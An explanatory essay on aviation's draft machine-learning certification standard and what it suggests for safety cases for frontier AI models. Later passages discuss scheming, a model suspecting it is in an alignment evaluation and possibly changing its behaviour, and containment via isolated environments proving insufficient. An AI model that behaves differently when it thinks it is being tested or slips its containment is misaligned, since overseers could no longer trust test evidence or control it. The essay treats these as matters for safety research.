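# What aviation's machine-learning certification work suggests for frontier AI safety

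## How aviation approves software and what the draft machine-learning standard adds

ARP6983, also numbered ED-324, is a draft standard for developing and assuring aircraft and air traffic systems that contain machine learning. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment) have been writing it in a joint committee since 2019. People concerned with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) often cite aviation as an industry that learned to keep a dangerous technology safe. Aviation developed its methods for software that people write by hand, so the committee has had to work out which of them still apply when the software comes from training on data.

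EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the committee hopes regulators will accept the standard as a means of compliance, a recognised way of showing that a product meets a rule. They have not done so yet because the standard is still unpublished. On 27 October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The rules it would be used to meet are also unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, had yet to respond to comments on its first AI proposal.

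SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from an August 2025 meeting with the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), publicly outlines Draft 7 of the standard. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a ballot at SAE and had just opened a public consultation. It warned that the content might change, so the final text may differ from Draft 7 in any detail.

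### Conventional approval

Approval of an aircraft system begins with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for how the system, in its surroundings, could cause harm. Engineers ask what would happen if each function failed or misbehaved. The worst credible outcome sets an assurance level, which determines how much rigour the developer must show. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, level B where it would be hazardous, level C where it would be major (roughly, a marked loss of safety margin or a much heavier load on the crew), level D where it would be minor, and level E where it would not affect safety. The level also depends on the type of aircraft. A catastrophic failure means level A on a large airliner but, EUROCAE notes, may require only level C on many light aircraft.

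Engineers then follow ARP4754, the guideline for whole systems, to break the aircraft's functions into requirements for each system and then for each item, which is a single piece of software or hardware. Programmers follow DO-178C, the guideline for software, to refine the software requirements until they are detailed enough to code from. DO-254 is the equivalent guideline for electronic hardware. Each step leaves a record, so a reviewer can trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it, or any requirement forward to its code and tests. Code that traces to no requirement is a warning sign because it may do something nobody asked for.

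Testing then works back up from the code to the assembled software to the system in the aircraft. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. A gap means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. Engineers call the whole process the V because, in a diagram, the descent through requirements and the climb through tests form that shape. An assurance level describes the care taken in all this work, not the software's failure rate.

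### Where machine learning breaks the method

The committee first asked how far these standards fit machine learning. Its answer was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (April 2021), known as the Statement of Concerns. It compares the existing standards with a typical machine-learning project and sets out what a new standard would need to provide. SAE International and EUROCAE later reduced the mismatch to a few contrasts. Machine learning starts from data, whereas conventional engineering starts from knowledge that people have written down. Nobody can directly follow the design of a complex model, whereas conventional software is designed for people to read. Unlike source code, the low-level design that a machine produces does not trace back to functional requirements.

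Suppose a manufacturer wants a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. Machine learning is used here because nobody can write down, as a list of requirements, what makes a patch of pixels a runway. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a talk by leaders of the committee, made the same point with pedestrian detection. So the developers collect images with the runway marked, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the marks. Nobody can explain why a weight is there the way a programmer can explain a line of code. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that a model's behaviour therefore cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it.

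Structural coverage also fails for neural networks. In hand-written code, a test runs some branches and not others, so engineers can use the coverage figure to see where to look next. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case, such as one photograph for the runway detector, can therefore give 100 per cent coverage.

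Machine learning also introduces errors that are not coding mistakes, so a reviewer who checked every line of the program would not find them. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, distinguish three kinds. Approximation error arises when the family of functions the designers chose does not contain the true one. Estimation error, or generalisation error, arises because the training data are only a sample of the world. Optimisation error arises when the training algorithm stops short of the best fit the data allow.

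Gabreau and colleagues asked whether the dataset could serve as the specification. If the dataset alone defined correct behaviour, nobody could ever call it wrong. A detector trained on data without snow-covered runways would fail in snow and still meet its specification. Some requirements therefore have to be written independently of the data, so that the data can be checked against them.

In the Statement of Concerns, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the committee also doubted whether developers could foresee unintended behaviour and whether designers and users could interpret what a model does. It asked how a component with statistical performance figures would fit among conventional, deterministic systems, and concluded that traditional methods are not enough on their own. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress, however, that a model's outputs are not random and that it responds consistently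 to similar inputs. Its logic comes from correlations in the data rather than from requirements that a person wrote.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, showed that a low-criticality machine-learning system can still meet every objective of the existing standards, given certain assumptions about how its developers work. Collins Aerospace also agreed with the FAA on a way to show compliance at assurance level D for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. But the standards require least of such low-criticality applications, and Collins still had to supply new kinds of evidence about its training data and the conditions of use. The case for a new standard is stronger at higher assurance levels.

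### The W-shaped process

The committee has left the existing standards unchanged and added a layer between the system and its items of software and hardware. This layer is made up of machine learning constituents, each consisting of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. SAE International and EUROCAE treat each constituent "as a single entity for assurance purposes". A constituent may contain several items or form part of one. Including the data processing makes sense, because a runway detector with perfect weights will still fail if the software that prepares its images crops them wrongly. The constituent's boundary also marks where work passes from ordinary system engineering to the new process and back again.

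The new process aims to provide learning assurance. In the EASA definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, this means planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have identified and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The constituent must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, and must generalise and withstand disturbances well enough. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA already thought assurance should shift to the data and the learning, and that the agency saw the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on data outside those samples.

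The committee in effect carried out a hazard analysis on the development process to decide what developers should have to show. Under the plan Gabreau and colleagues described, a subgroup would map the life cycle of a model, list the faults that could enter at each stage, and work out the worst credible effect of each fault on the finished model. The subgroup would write an objective to prevent or catch a fault only if its effect could harm safety, and would grade the objective by assurance level. The resulting draft sets objectives and leaves the choice of tools and methods to the developer.

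The work follows a W-shaped sequence made of two Vs. The first, the design V, produces and checks a trained model. The second, the implementation V, turns that model into something that runs on an aircraft. The sequence starts at the top left of the W with the system requirements and the assurance level, which come from the usual hazard analysis. That analysis is still compulsory.

The design V starts with requirements for the constituent. Engineers decide what the model has to do, how well, and under what conditions. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) derives the constituent's operational design domain (the stated conditions under which it is designed to work) from that of the whole detection system, then uses it to shape the dataset. For the runway detector, the requirements might specify how far away it must find a runway and in what weather. The requirements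 are then validated, meaning checked for correctness and completeness, before anybody relies on them.

In the next step, data management, developers set quality criteria, collect and prepare the data, and divide them into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to compare and tune candidate models, and the test set for the final check. They must keep the test set out of training, because otherwise the detector could score well by memorising the test images.

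In model design, developers choose an architecture, train the model and optimise it. Verification then covers the datasets, the data processing and the model. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), data scientists verify the trained model by comparing its predictions with the right answers on the test set. They use one or more measures of error to assess performance, stability, robustness and the ability to generalise, and check that each measure stays within a bound the designer has set.

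SAE International and EUROCAE treat a machine-learning model as safe if it meets agreed performance thresholds, with some error accepted. Once deployed, however, the model is software like any other and either qualifies or does not. A statistical test result therefore has to support a yes-or-no decision, and that decision depends heavily on whether the thresholds and test data were right. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related concern from the FAA that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the deployed model.

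A document called the model description sits between the two Vs. A newly trained model is still inside a training framework, along with things an aircraft doesn't need, such as the learning rate. The description leaves these out and records the model unambiguously as a graph of mathematical operations. In the implementation V, software and hardware engineers build from the description under DO-178C and DO-254, much as they would from any other specification. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for running neural networks, a main purpose of the draft is to reuse these established guidelines.

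The remaining check, which has no close counterpart in conventional software, is whether the deployed model behaves like the trained one. The two can differ because the aircraft's computer may store numbers with fewer digits or add them in a different order, which changes the rounding. The compiler may also move an intermediate result from a processor register to memory and round it on the way. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers cannot verify this match item by item and have to assess it once the model is in its wider system or software.

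Valot and colleagues propose a way of doing so that avoids repeating every test on the aircraft's hardware. Write f for the right answer, f₁ for the trained model's answer and f₂ for the deployed model's answer, and take the largest gap over all the test inputs. Then

max |f − f₂| ≤ max |f − f₁| + max |f₁ − f₂|

If the designer allows an error of at most R, the deployed model stays within that limit as long as it never differs from the trained model by more than R − max |f − f₁|, which is R minus the trained model's largest error. Suppose the runway detector may misplace the runway's edge by up to 10 pixels and the trained network is never off by more than 8. The implementers can then allow up to 2 pixels for rounding and other discrepancies. If the trained network's error already reaches 10 pixels, they must reproduce the network exactly.

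How closely the two models match depends on how much detail the model description specifies. Valot and colleagues distinguish four degrees of detail: the mathematics alone; the mathematics and the number formats; those plus the order of every elementary operation; and all of these plus the assignment of operations to particular hardware. At the fourth degree, the two models give identical outputs to the last bit. Each further degree takes more work but leaves a smaller discrepancy to allow for. In their industrial test cases, implementations with reduced numerical precision could still satisfy the properties that the trained model had shown. However, the inequality holds only over the test inputs, so it extends the test results to the aircraft but doesn't make them stronger evidence. If the trained model performs badly in snow and the test set contains no snow, the tests will miss the problem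 and a faithful copy will share it.

### Limits of the first issue

The standard's first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground-based air traffic systems, but it allows only a small part of machine learning.

The draft standard accepts only offline supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples before the system enters service. The committee says it did this to limit risk, by ruling out learning in operation and restricting how developers can integrate the model. The choice also follows earlier work: Delseny and colleagues called passive offline supervised learning a reasonable first step towards certification, and *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) had the same scope. Labels give the verifier right answers against which to measure error. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and collecting rewards,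 so the data it receives depends on its actions, and there may be no list of right answers. The committee has deferred reinforcement learning to a second issue of the standard.

The model must also stay frozen once deployed. All the evidence from the W-shaped process concerns one set of weights, and a model that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the one that passed. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA's guidance calls for an analysis of which objectives to reassess even when only the hardware or software platform running the model changes. The FAA likewise distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and will begin with the learned kind.

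The standard covers nothing above level C, or above the equivalent levels for ground systems, so an applicant whose hazard analysis gives level A or B can't use it. SAE International and EUROCAE present the cap as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues say more bluntly that the committee, including regulators, has not agreed on what guidance for levels A and B should contain. EASA is starting with the same cap because there is little operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. It also doesn't let a developer claim a lower level for a model merely because the model is a small part of a larger system.

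On a large airliner, the cap keeps machine learning out of any function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It may not do so on many light aircraft, where even a function whose failure would be catastrophic can require only level C, so a limit expressed in levels would not by itself exclude it. The level indicates how much rigour regulators demand for a given kind of aircraft, and the same level can correspond to quite different harm on different aircraft.

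Finally, the first issue leaves out information security and human factors, such as how pilots or controllers understand a model's output and how far they trust it. The committee's August 2025 slides gave no explicit reason, but both subgroups were at an early stage, which explains much of the omission. The security subgroup had won approval only in July and was still writing its charter. The human factors subgroup had a charter and was planning to choose use cases. As of October 2026, EUROCAE lists a separate draft report on each subject. Both are titled as assessments of concerns, the stage the committee reached for machine learning as a whole in 2021.

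## The case for arguing frontier AI safety as safety engineers do

Some people who look to aviation want frontier AI companies to argue for safety as safety engineers do. Before releasing a powerful model, a company would write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out the proposal at length and recommends it partly because nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar framework a few months earlier.

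Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with rulebooks. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to assure safety by following set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey every rule without thinking through how its plant might kill someone. To make a safety case, a company has to do that thinking and persuade a reviewer that the plant is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

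Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets the conditions under which the case holds. The developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. Everyone starts by presuming that the system is unsafe. A developer that shows it followed a standard, ran the best available tests or kept to its own safety policy must also explain why doing so makes the risk acceptable.

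Their example is a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model is too weak to do such harm even if it tried. Experts choose red lines, which are abilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe, and testers check that the model crosses none of them. The safety case includes a margin for better prompting and further training, and the developer needs a new case once improvements use up that margin. Buhl and colleagues say that developers of more dangerous systems would have to argue that safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe, and they concede that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

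Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research programme in 2024. OpenAI later went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, by saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

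*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes what the guidelines require. The case has to cover how the developers train the model to behave, how they confine it and how they monitor it. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to answer it. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader review the case, and each has a veto. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if something, such as a new security vulnerability, could invalidate the case. The company was still putting these rules into effect in September.

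By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and two required reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* links the changes to a July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded from the incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. A safety case that relied on isolation alone would have been wrong, which is a fair argument for requiring developers to write such assumptions down where others can challenge them.

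Outside review is less developed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from the same week, lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. However, the vetoes described in September belong to OpenAI's own executives, whereas an aircraft maker has to convince a regulator.

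### How far aviation uses safety cases

Aviation is only a partial precedent for arguing safety this way. To get airliner software approved under DO-178C, a developer shows that it has met a list of objectives, 71 at level A and 26 at level D. The guideline does not explain why meeting them makes the software safe enough. Michael Holloway, a NASA researcher, reconstructed the missing argument in a project sponsored jointly by NASA and the FAA, and published it in 2015 as *Explicate '78*. Holloway called the assurance case in DO-178C implicit, because applicants rely on the reasons behind the objectives without having to state them.

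Under the definition Buhl and colleagues use, a safety case must do more than show compliance. Approval of civil airborne software, the part of aviation closest to AI, relies on a record of compliance, so it is a poor precedent for their proposal. It suggests instead that an industry can become very safe by agreeing on a list of things to do, if its experts have had decades to learn what belongs on the list. Frontier developers have not had that time, which is perhaps a better reason than the precedent to ask them to argue explicitly that their systems are safe.

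Other parts of aviation do use explicit arguments. Under EU rules, an air traffic services provider that changes its system must give a complete, documented and valid argument that the change meets its safety criteria. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that links each claim to the smaller claims and evidence that support it. The draft machine-learning standard will have to serve both traditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will recognise it only if it continues to cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft.

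Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer. They note that most practitioners think safety cases work, but that critics say such cases give false assurance.

The best-known failure of a safety case comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence over the preceding years, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have found the design flaws behind the fire and prevented the loss. The people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe, so they treated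 the job as paperwork. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what their authors already believed. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case had a dedicated adviser, a military customer and no pressure from a product launch, yet it was still flawed. A company preparing to release a model has much stronger reasons to want its safety case to reach a particular conclusion.

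### Arguing from the whole life of a system

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think frontier developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Their main complaint is that developers start the argument too late. A developer finishes a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad enough. Clymer and colleagues, for example, concentrate on the decision to deploy and on a limited "deployment window". Safety engineers argue from decisions that people make throughout a system's life, from the first design to retirement. Aircraft are safe because engineers made particular choices to reduce the chance of harm, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers do test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but that test is one step among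 many.

If this is right, it weakens the original argument. Both founding papers recommend safety cases because other industries use them, but that reasoning holds only if developers also adopt the practices that made safety cases useful there. Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how particular cases are built. In one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

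To argue safety as safety engineers do, developers would begin with the hazards. They would remove each hazard if they could, and otherwise reduce its likelihood or severity. They would then record the remaining risk, and a named risk owner would decide whether to accept it. For example, a model might help somebody make a chemical weapon because its training data contain relevant knowledge, and the dataset is too large for the developers to remove all of it. They train the model to refuse such requests, find that the refusals are imperfect, and add another safeguard. The risk owner then accepts the remaining risk or funds more work. An outsider can follow the record and ask why the developers stopped where they did.

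OpenAI's later guidelines address part of the criticism. They apply before and during training, and include checks on the training data and on the automatic graders that reward the model. But they begin with reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues want the safety argument to start earlier, with decisions about the model's architecture and its pretraining, when it learns most of what it knows.

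Ryan Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, worries instead that companies will not produce serious safety cases at all. Greenblatt has estimated a less than 20 per cent chance that frontier companies will manage high-assurance cases if AI that outperforms top human experts arrives within about four years. Greenblatt uses "high assurance" to mean roughly a 0.25 per cent limit on the existential risk that a company creates over its lifetime. A developer would have to protect the model from the most capable state hackers and show that it was not scheming, that is, secretly working towards aims of its own. Greenblatt thinks that even very favourable evidence might only reduce the probability of scheming to around 3 per cent, which is still more than ten times too high. Greenblatt also does not expect a company to stop alone because it could not make its case, since its competitors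 would carry on.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, adds that writing a safety case could make researchers think worse. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons why it is safe, and a company that intends to go ahead regardless will press for a flattering document. Greenblatt would have companies publish risk reports instead, presenting the evidence on both sides and identifying where there is too little to rule out a danger. Greenblatt also gives the main objection, which is that evidence will be sparse and companies can avoid looking for more. If the public asks whether anyone has proved danger, the answer will usually be no and development will continue, whereas a company that has to prove safety may fail to do so. Greenblatt accepts that the burden of proof should rest on developers, but doubts that a failed safety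 case would lead anyone to act.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described the frontier version of the safety case, not the real one. Safety engineers, they say, use a safety case to collect evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants. This answers the complaint about evidence better than the one about motives. People can still collect evidence selectively when they collect it for longer, and those who wrote the Nimrod safety case belonged to the tradition that Feakins and colleagues recommend. Haddon-Cave's own remedy resembled Greenblatt's. He proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases", which the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected. The dissenting report in OpenAI's guidelines addresses motives more directly, since it gives somebody the job of arguing the other side. How much it helps will depend on whether developers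 ever stop a run because of a good dissent.

### Evidence of process and evidence of behaviour

The dispute about safety cases is fundamentally about evidence. A developer can show how carefully it built a system or how the finished system behaves, and these two kinds of evidence have complementary strengths and weaknesses.

Feakins and colleagues want frontier developers to give more evidence of process. Meanwhile the FAA's concern about the draft standard is that it asks for too little evidence of behaviour. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, the agency has described to industry six characteristics that determine whether a trained model will reliably meet its requirements:

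- precision, or how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data used to build it
- behaviour, which covers both what the model does within its operational design domain and what it does with inputs from outside
- expected error, a statistical measure of how wrong its predictions will be in use
- level of confidence, a quantitative assessment of how good the calculated output is
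- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- data completeness, meaning that the data cover the whole range of valid inputs

The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for each system in these terms and then show that the deployed system meets them. For the runway detector, a sensitivity requirement might limit how far the detected edge can move when a little glare falls on the lens. The applicant would have to measure that movement, because documentation of the training, however thorough, could not show that the detector stays within the limit.

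The two demands conflict less than they seem to. Conventional aviation software comes with extensive process evidence, and the FAA doubts that this evidence carries over to a model that nobody wrote line by line. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about frontier models, whose capabilities developers discover after training instead of specifying beforehand. An engine designer can calculate what a thicker blade will do, but a developer who filters the training data has to test the model to find out what the filtering achieved. The worked example from Feakins and colleagues also depends on testing. Their diagram traces the control of two hazards through development, deployment and later use, but much of the evidence at the bottom is measured behaviour, such as the percentage by which filtering cut harmful outputs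 (the percentages are still placeholders).

Measuring behaviour has a limit of its own, which comes from simple arithmetic. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, every value of p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, for small p,

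p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the testers see a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. If the developers then change the system to fix the fault, the count strictly has to start again.

If each hour of operation counts as a trial, testers need about 300,000 hours without a failure to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, roughly what regulators tolerate for a major failure on a large airliner. A hundred test rigs could log those hours in four months. For a catastrophic failure, the corresponding rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and showing it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years on a hundred rigs. So for a large airliner, the draft standard's cap at level C is about where testing stops being practical.

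This is why aviation regulators assign software a level of rigour instead of requiring a measured probability of failure. At level A, testing can't demonstrate the reliability passengers need, so process evidence has to make up the difference. Confidence in that evidence rests on engineering judgement and a long service record, not on a calculation. The judgement can be wrong from the start, as it was when engineers underestimated a hazard on the Boeing 737 MAX.

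Frontier developers can run tests in parallel far more cheaply than aircraft makers can, but their products are also used far more. If a model passes a million independent test prompts, its failure rate is probably below three in a million. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are working instructions for a weapon. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a target of one catastrophe in ten million years, and confirming it by waiting for catastrophes would take 30 million years of deployment. Their inability argument avoids this problem because testers look for an ability, which shows up far more often than a disaster does. The argument works only if the model shows in tests what it can do elsewhere.

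The 3/n rule similarly assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. For a runway detector, this mostly means collecting images in the right weather. Some users of a frontier model deliberately search for the rare requests that get past its safeguards, so their requests are not a random sample. The model may also detect that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

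That figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96 per cent of cases. The tests might still be representative if the model suspected a test equally often in ordinary use. But testers can no longer assume this, and running more tests of the same kind does not help, because a million trials that the model recognises as tests show only how it behaves when it suspects one. OpenAI's September guidelines, as 卜 describes them, tell developers to track whether models notice that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A safety case that relies on clean test results needs a measurement of that adjustment before a large number of tests can add much evidence.

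## The case that a general-purpose model lacks the limits certification needs

A test result is evidence about real use only if somebody has defined the conditions of that use. Aviation engineers define them in an operational design domain before they train a model. Nobody has written one for a frontier model, and some safety engineers think this is a bigger obstacle to certification than the opacity of neural networks.

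### A network with a stated domain

The cruising-altitude network from Collins Aerospace shows how a stated domain helps. It does the job of an existing algorithm with much less computing power, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins deliberately chose a modest application. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told a conference panel that the aim was to test the certification path and that the work with the FAA took more than a year.

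According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, its data collection and its training, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. The two sides then recorded in an issue paper how Collins would show compliance. The FAA uses issue papers to settle new certification questions case by case. The agreement covers this one function at level D.

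Suppose a network of this kind takes six inputs, such as the aircraft's weight and the outside temperature. (The figures here are illustrative, not Collins's.) Engineers can set a minimum and a maximum for each input and divide each range into ten bands, which gives a million (10⁶) combinations. A computer can check whether the data cover every combination. Where an older algorithm already supplies the right answers, engineers can also generate examples for any combinations the data miss.

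Now take a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of possible prompts exactly 100 tokens long is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

and no dataset will cover a noticeable fraction of them.

The size of that number is a little misleading, however. There are far more possible colour images of 640 by 640 pixels, roughly 10 to the power of 3 million, and engineers still write domains for image detectors. They can because a few facts about the scene determine most of what matters in the image. For the drone detector in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, the domain includes the type and size of the drone, the kind of landscape, the time of day and the lighting. Distant aeroplanes look like drones, so the engineers suggest forbidding installation near airports to make such sightings rare enough.

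Nobody has a comparable short list for prompts. A tester could sort them by language, subject and length, but a question about detecting a nerve agent and a question about making one could fall in the same group. Good behaviour on the first would be little evidence of good behaviour on the second. A frontier model therefore lacks a description of its inputs under which similar cases get similar treatment.

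### Data and generalisation

Data assurance means showing that the training and test data are correct, complete and representative of the operational design domain. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA expects developers to define quality requirements for the data, including label accuracy, and then verify the data against them. Developers must also document the whole path from raw data to finished model, so that an auditor can trace an anomaly to its cause.

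In the drone project, such a check caught a flaw in the training data. The domain required drones to appear evenly across the image, but in 70 per cent of the original examples the drone was in a narrow area at the centre. A network trained on those images might have learned to look for drones mainly in the middle and missed one entering from the side. The engineers made new images with the drones moved to random positions, and these and other additions more than tripled the dataset. They could recognise the clustering as an error because they had already written down what the distribution should be.

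EASA also wants a quantifiable bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the model may do on new data than on the data its developers have seen. One simple bound uses the test set. If a frozen model makes errors on a share e of n independent test cases, then with 95 per cent confidence its true error rate is at most

e + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 test images, the extra term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a detector that fails on 2 per cent of them has a true error rate below about 3.2 per cent. As with the 3/n rule, this holds only if the test cases are independent and representative of real use. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* warns that several images of one drone intrusion are dependent data. If the 10,000 images came from only 100 flights, n might be closer to 100 and the extra term closer to 12 points. For a frontier model, representativeness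 is harder to achieve than independence, because nobody can specify the distribution from which to draw the test prompts.

EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting its objectives. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied whether data are representative and whether models generalise and are robust. For data quality, EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* offers a grid for selecting among methods, but a developer still has to choose one and justify the choice. The project reported in 2024, yet *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still calls how to achieve EASA's objectives "an open question", because the agency does not specify tools or processes. Developers of narrow aviation systems with written domains are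 therefore still working out how to supply this evidence.

### The steps that need a known use

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, have compared frontier AI with the way engineers build critical systems such as flight controls. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, simplify the traditional process to eight steps:

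1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the people involved.
2. State what effects the system should have on that environment.
3. Analyse the hazards that could arise from the two together.
4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Validate those requirements by checking that they deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
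7. Build it, and verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
8. Make the overall case that all this work was sufficient.

Machine learning of any kind makes specification and verification hard, because engineers do not know in detail how a trained model works. A foundation model (a general model on which others build applications) also makes the first five steps hard, because its developer does not know where people will use it, what equipment will surround it or who will rely on its answers. A hospital and a games company might build on the same model, and the hazards in the two uses would have almost nothing in common.

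The early steps are also where aviation's failures occur. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis and testing. They attribute all such accidents to inadequate validation of the safety requirements, often resulting from earlier mistakes. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, engineers had not addressed the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. A frontier developer that tests its model thoroughly without knowing how it will be used may therefore be neglecting the most important work. Aviation's good record on verification also depends on engineers understanding their software, so frontier developers can't assume their own verification will be as reliable.

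The FAA's practice follows the same reasoning. It certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. It approves software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the hazards arise in the software's surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby compare general good practice in software to the quality of the metal in a component, which engineers expect but which doesn't show that the aircraft is safe. They find that much of the discussion of AI assurance concerns this general kind of quality.

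Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, applied the idea of a domain to AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf objected to treating a model's alignment with human values as if it were safety in the engineering sense. Khlaaf argued that an assessor can't work out a system's hazards, or judge whether it is safe, without knowing what it is for and the conditions in which it should operate, and so proposed building the risk assessment around an operational design domain.

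A developer could respond by assuming the worst about every use. Bloomfield and Rushby think the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit do roughly this by concentrating on catastrophic misuse. The two complain, however, that nobody explained how those dangers were chosen. Nuclear engineers also plan for worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, but they choose them systematically so that a plant built to survive them will survive lesser events too. It is hard to see which worst cases would give the same assurance for a general-purpose model. A model that refuses to help with weapons may still recommend the wrong dose to a patient, and minor faults of that sort can add up to an intolerable risk when millions of people use the same system.

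### A frontier model against the draft standard

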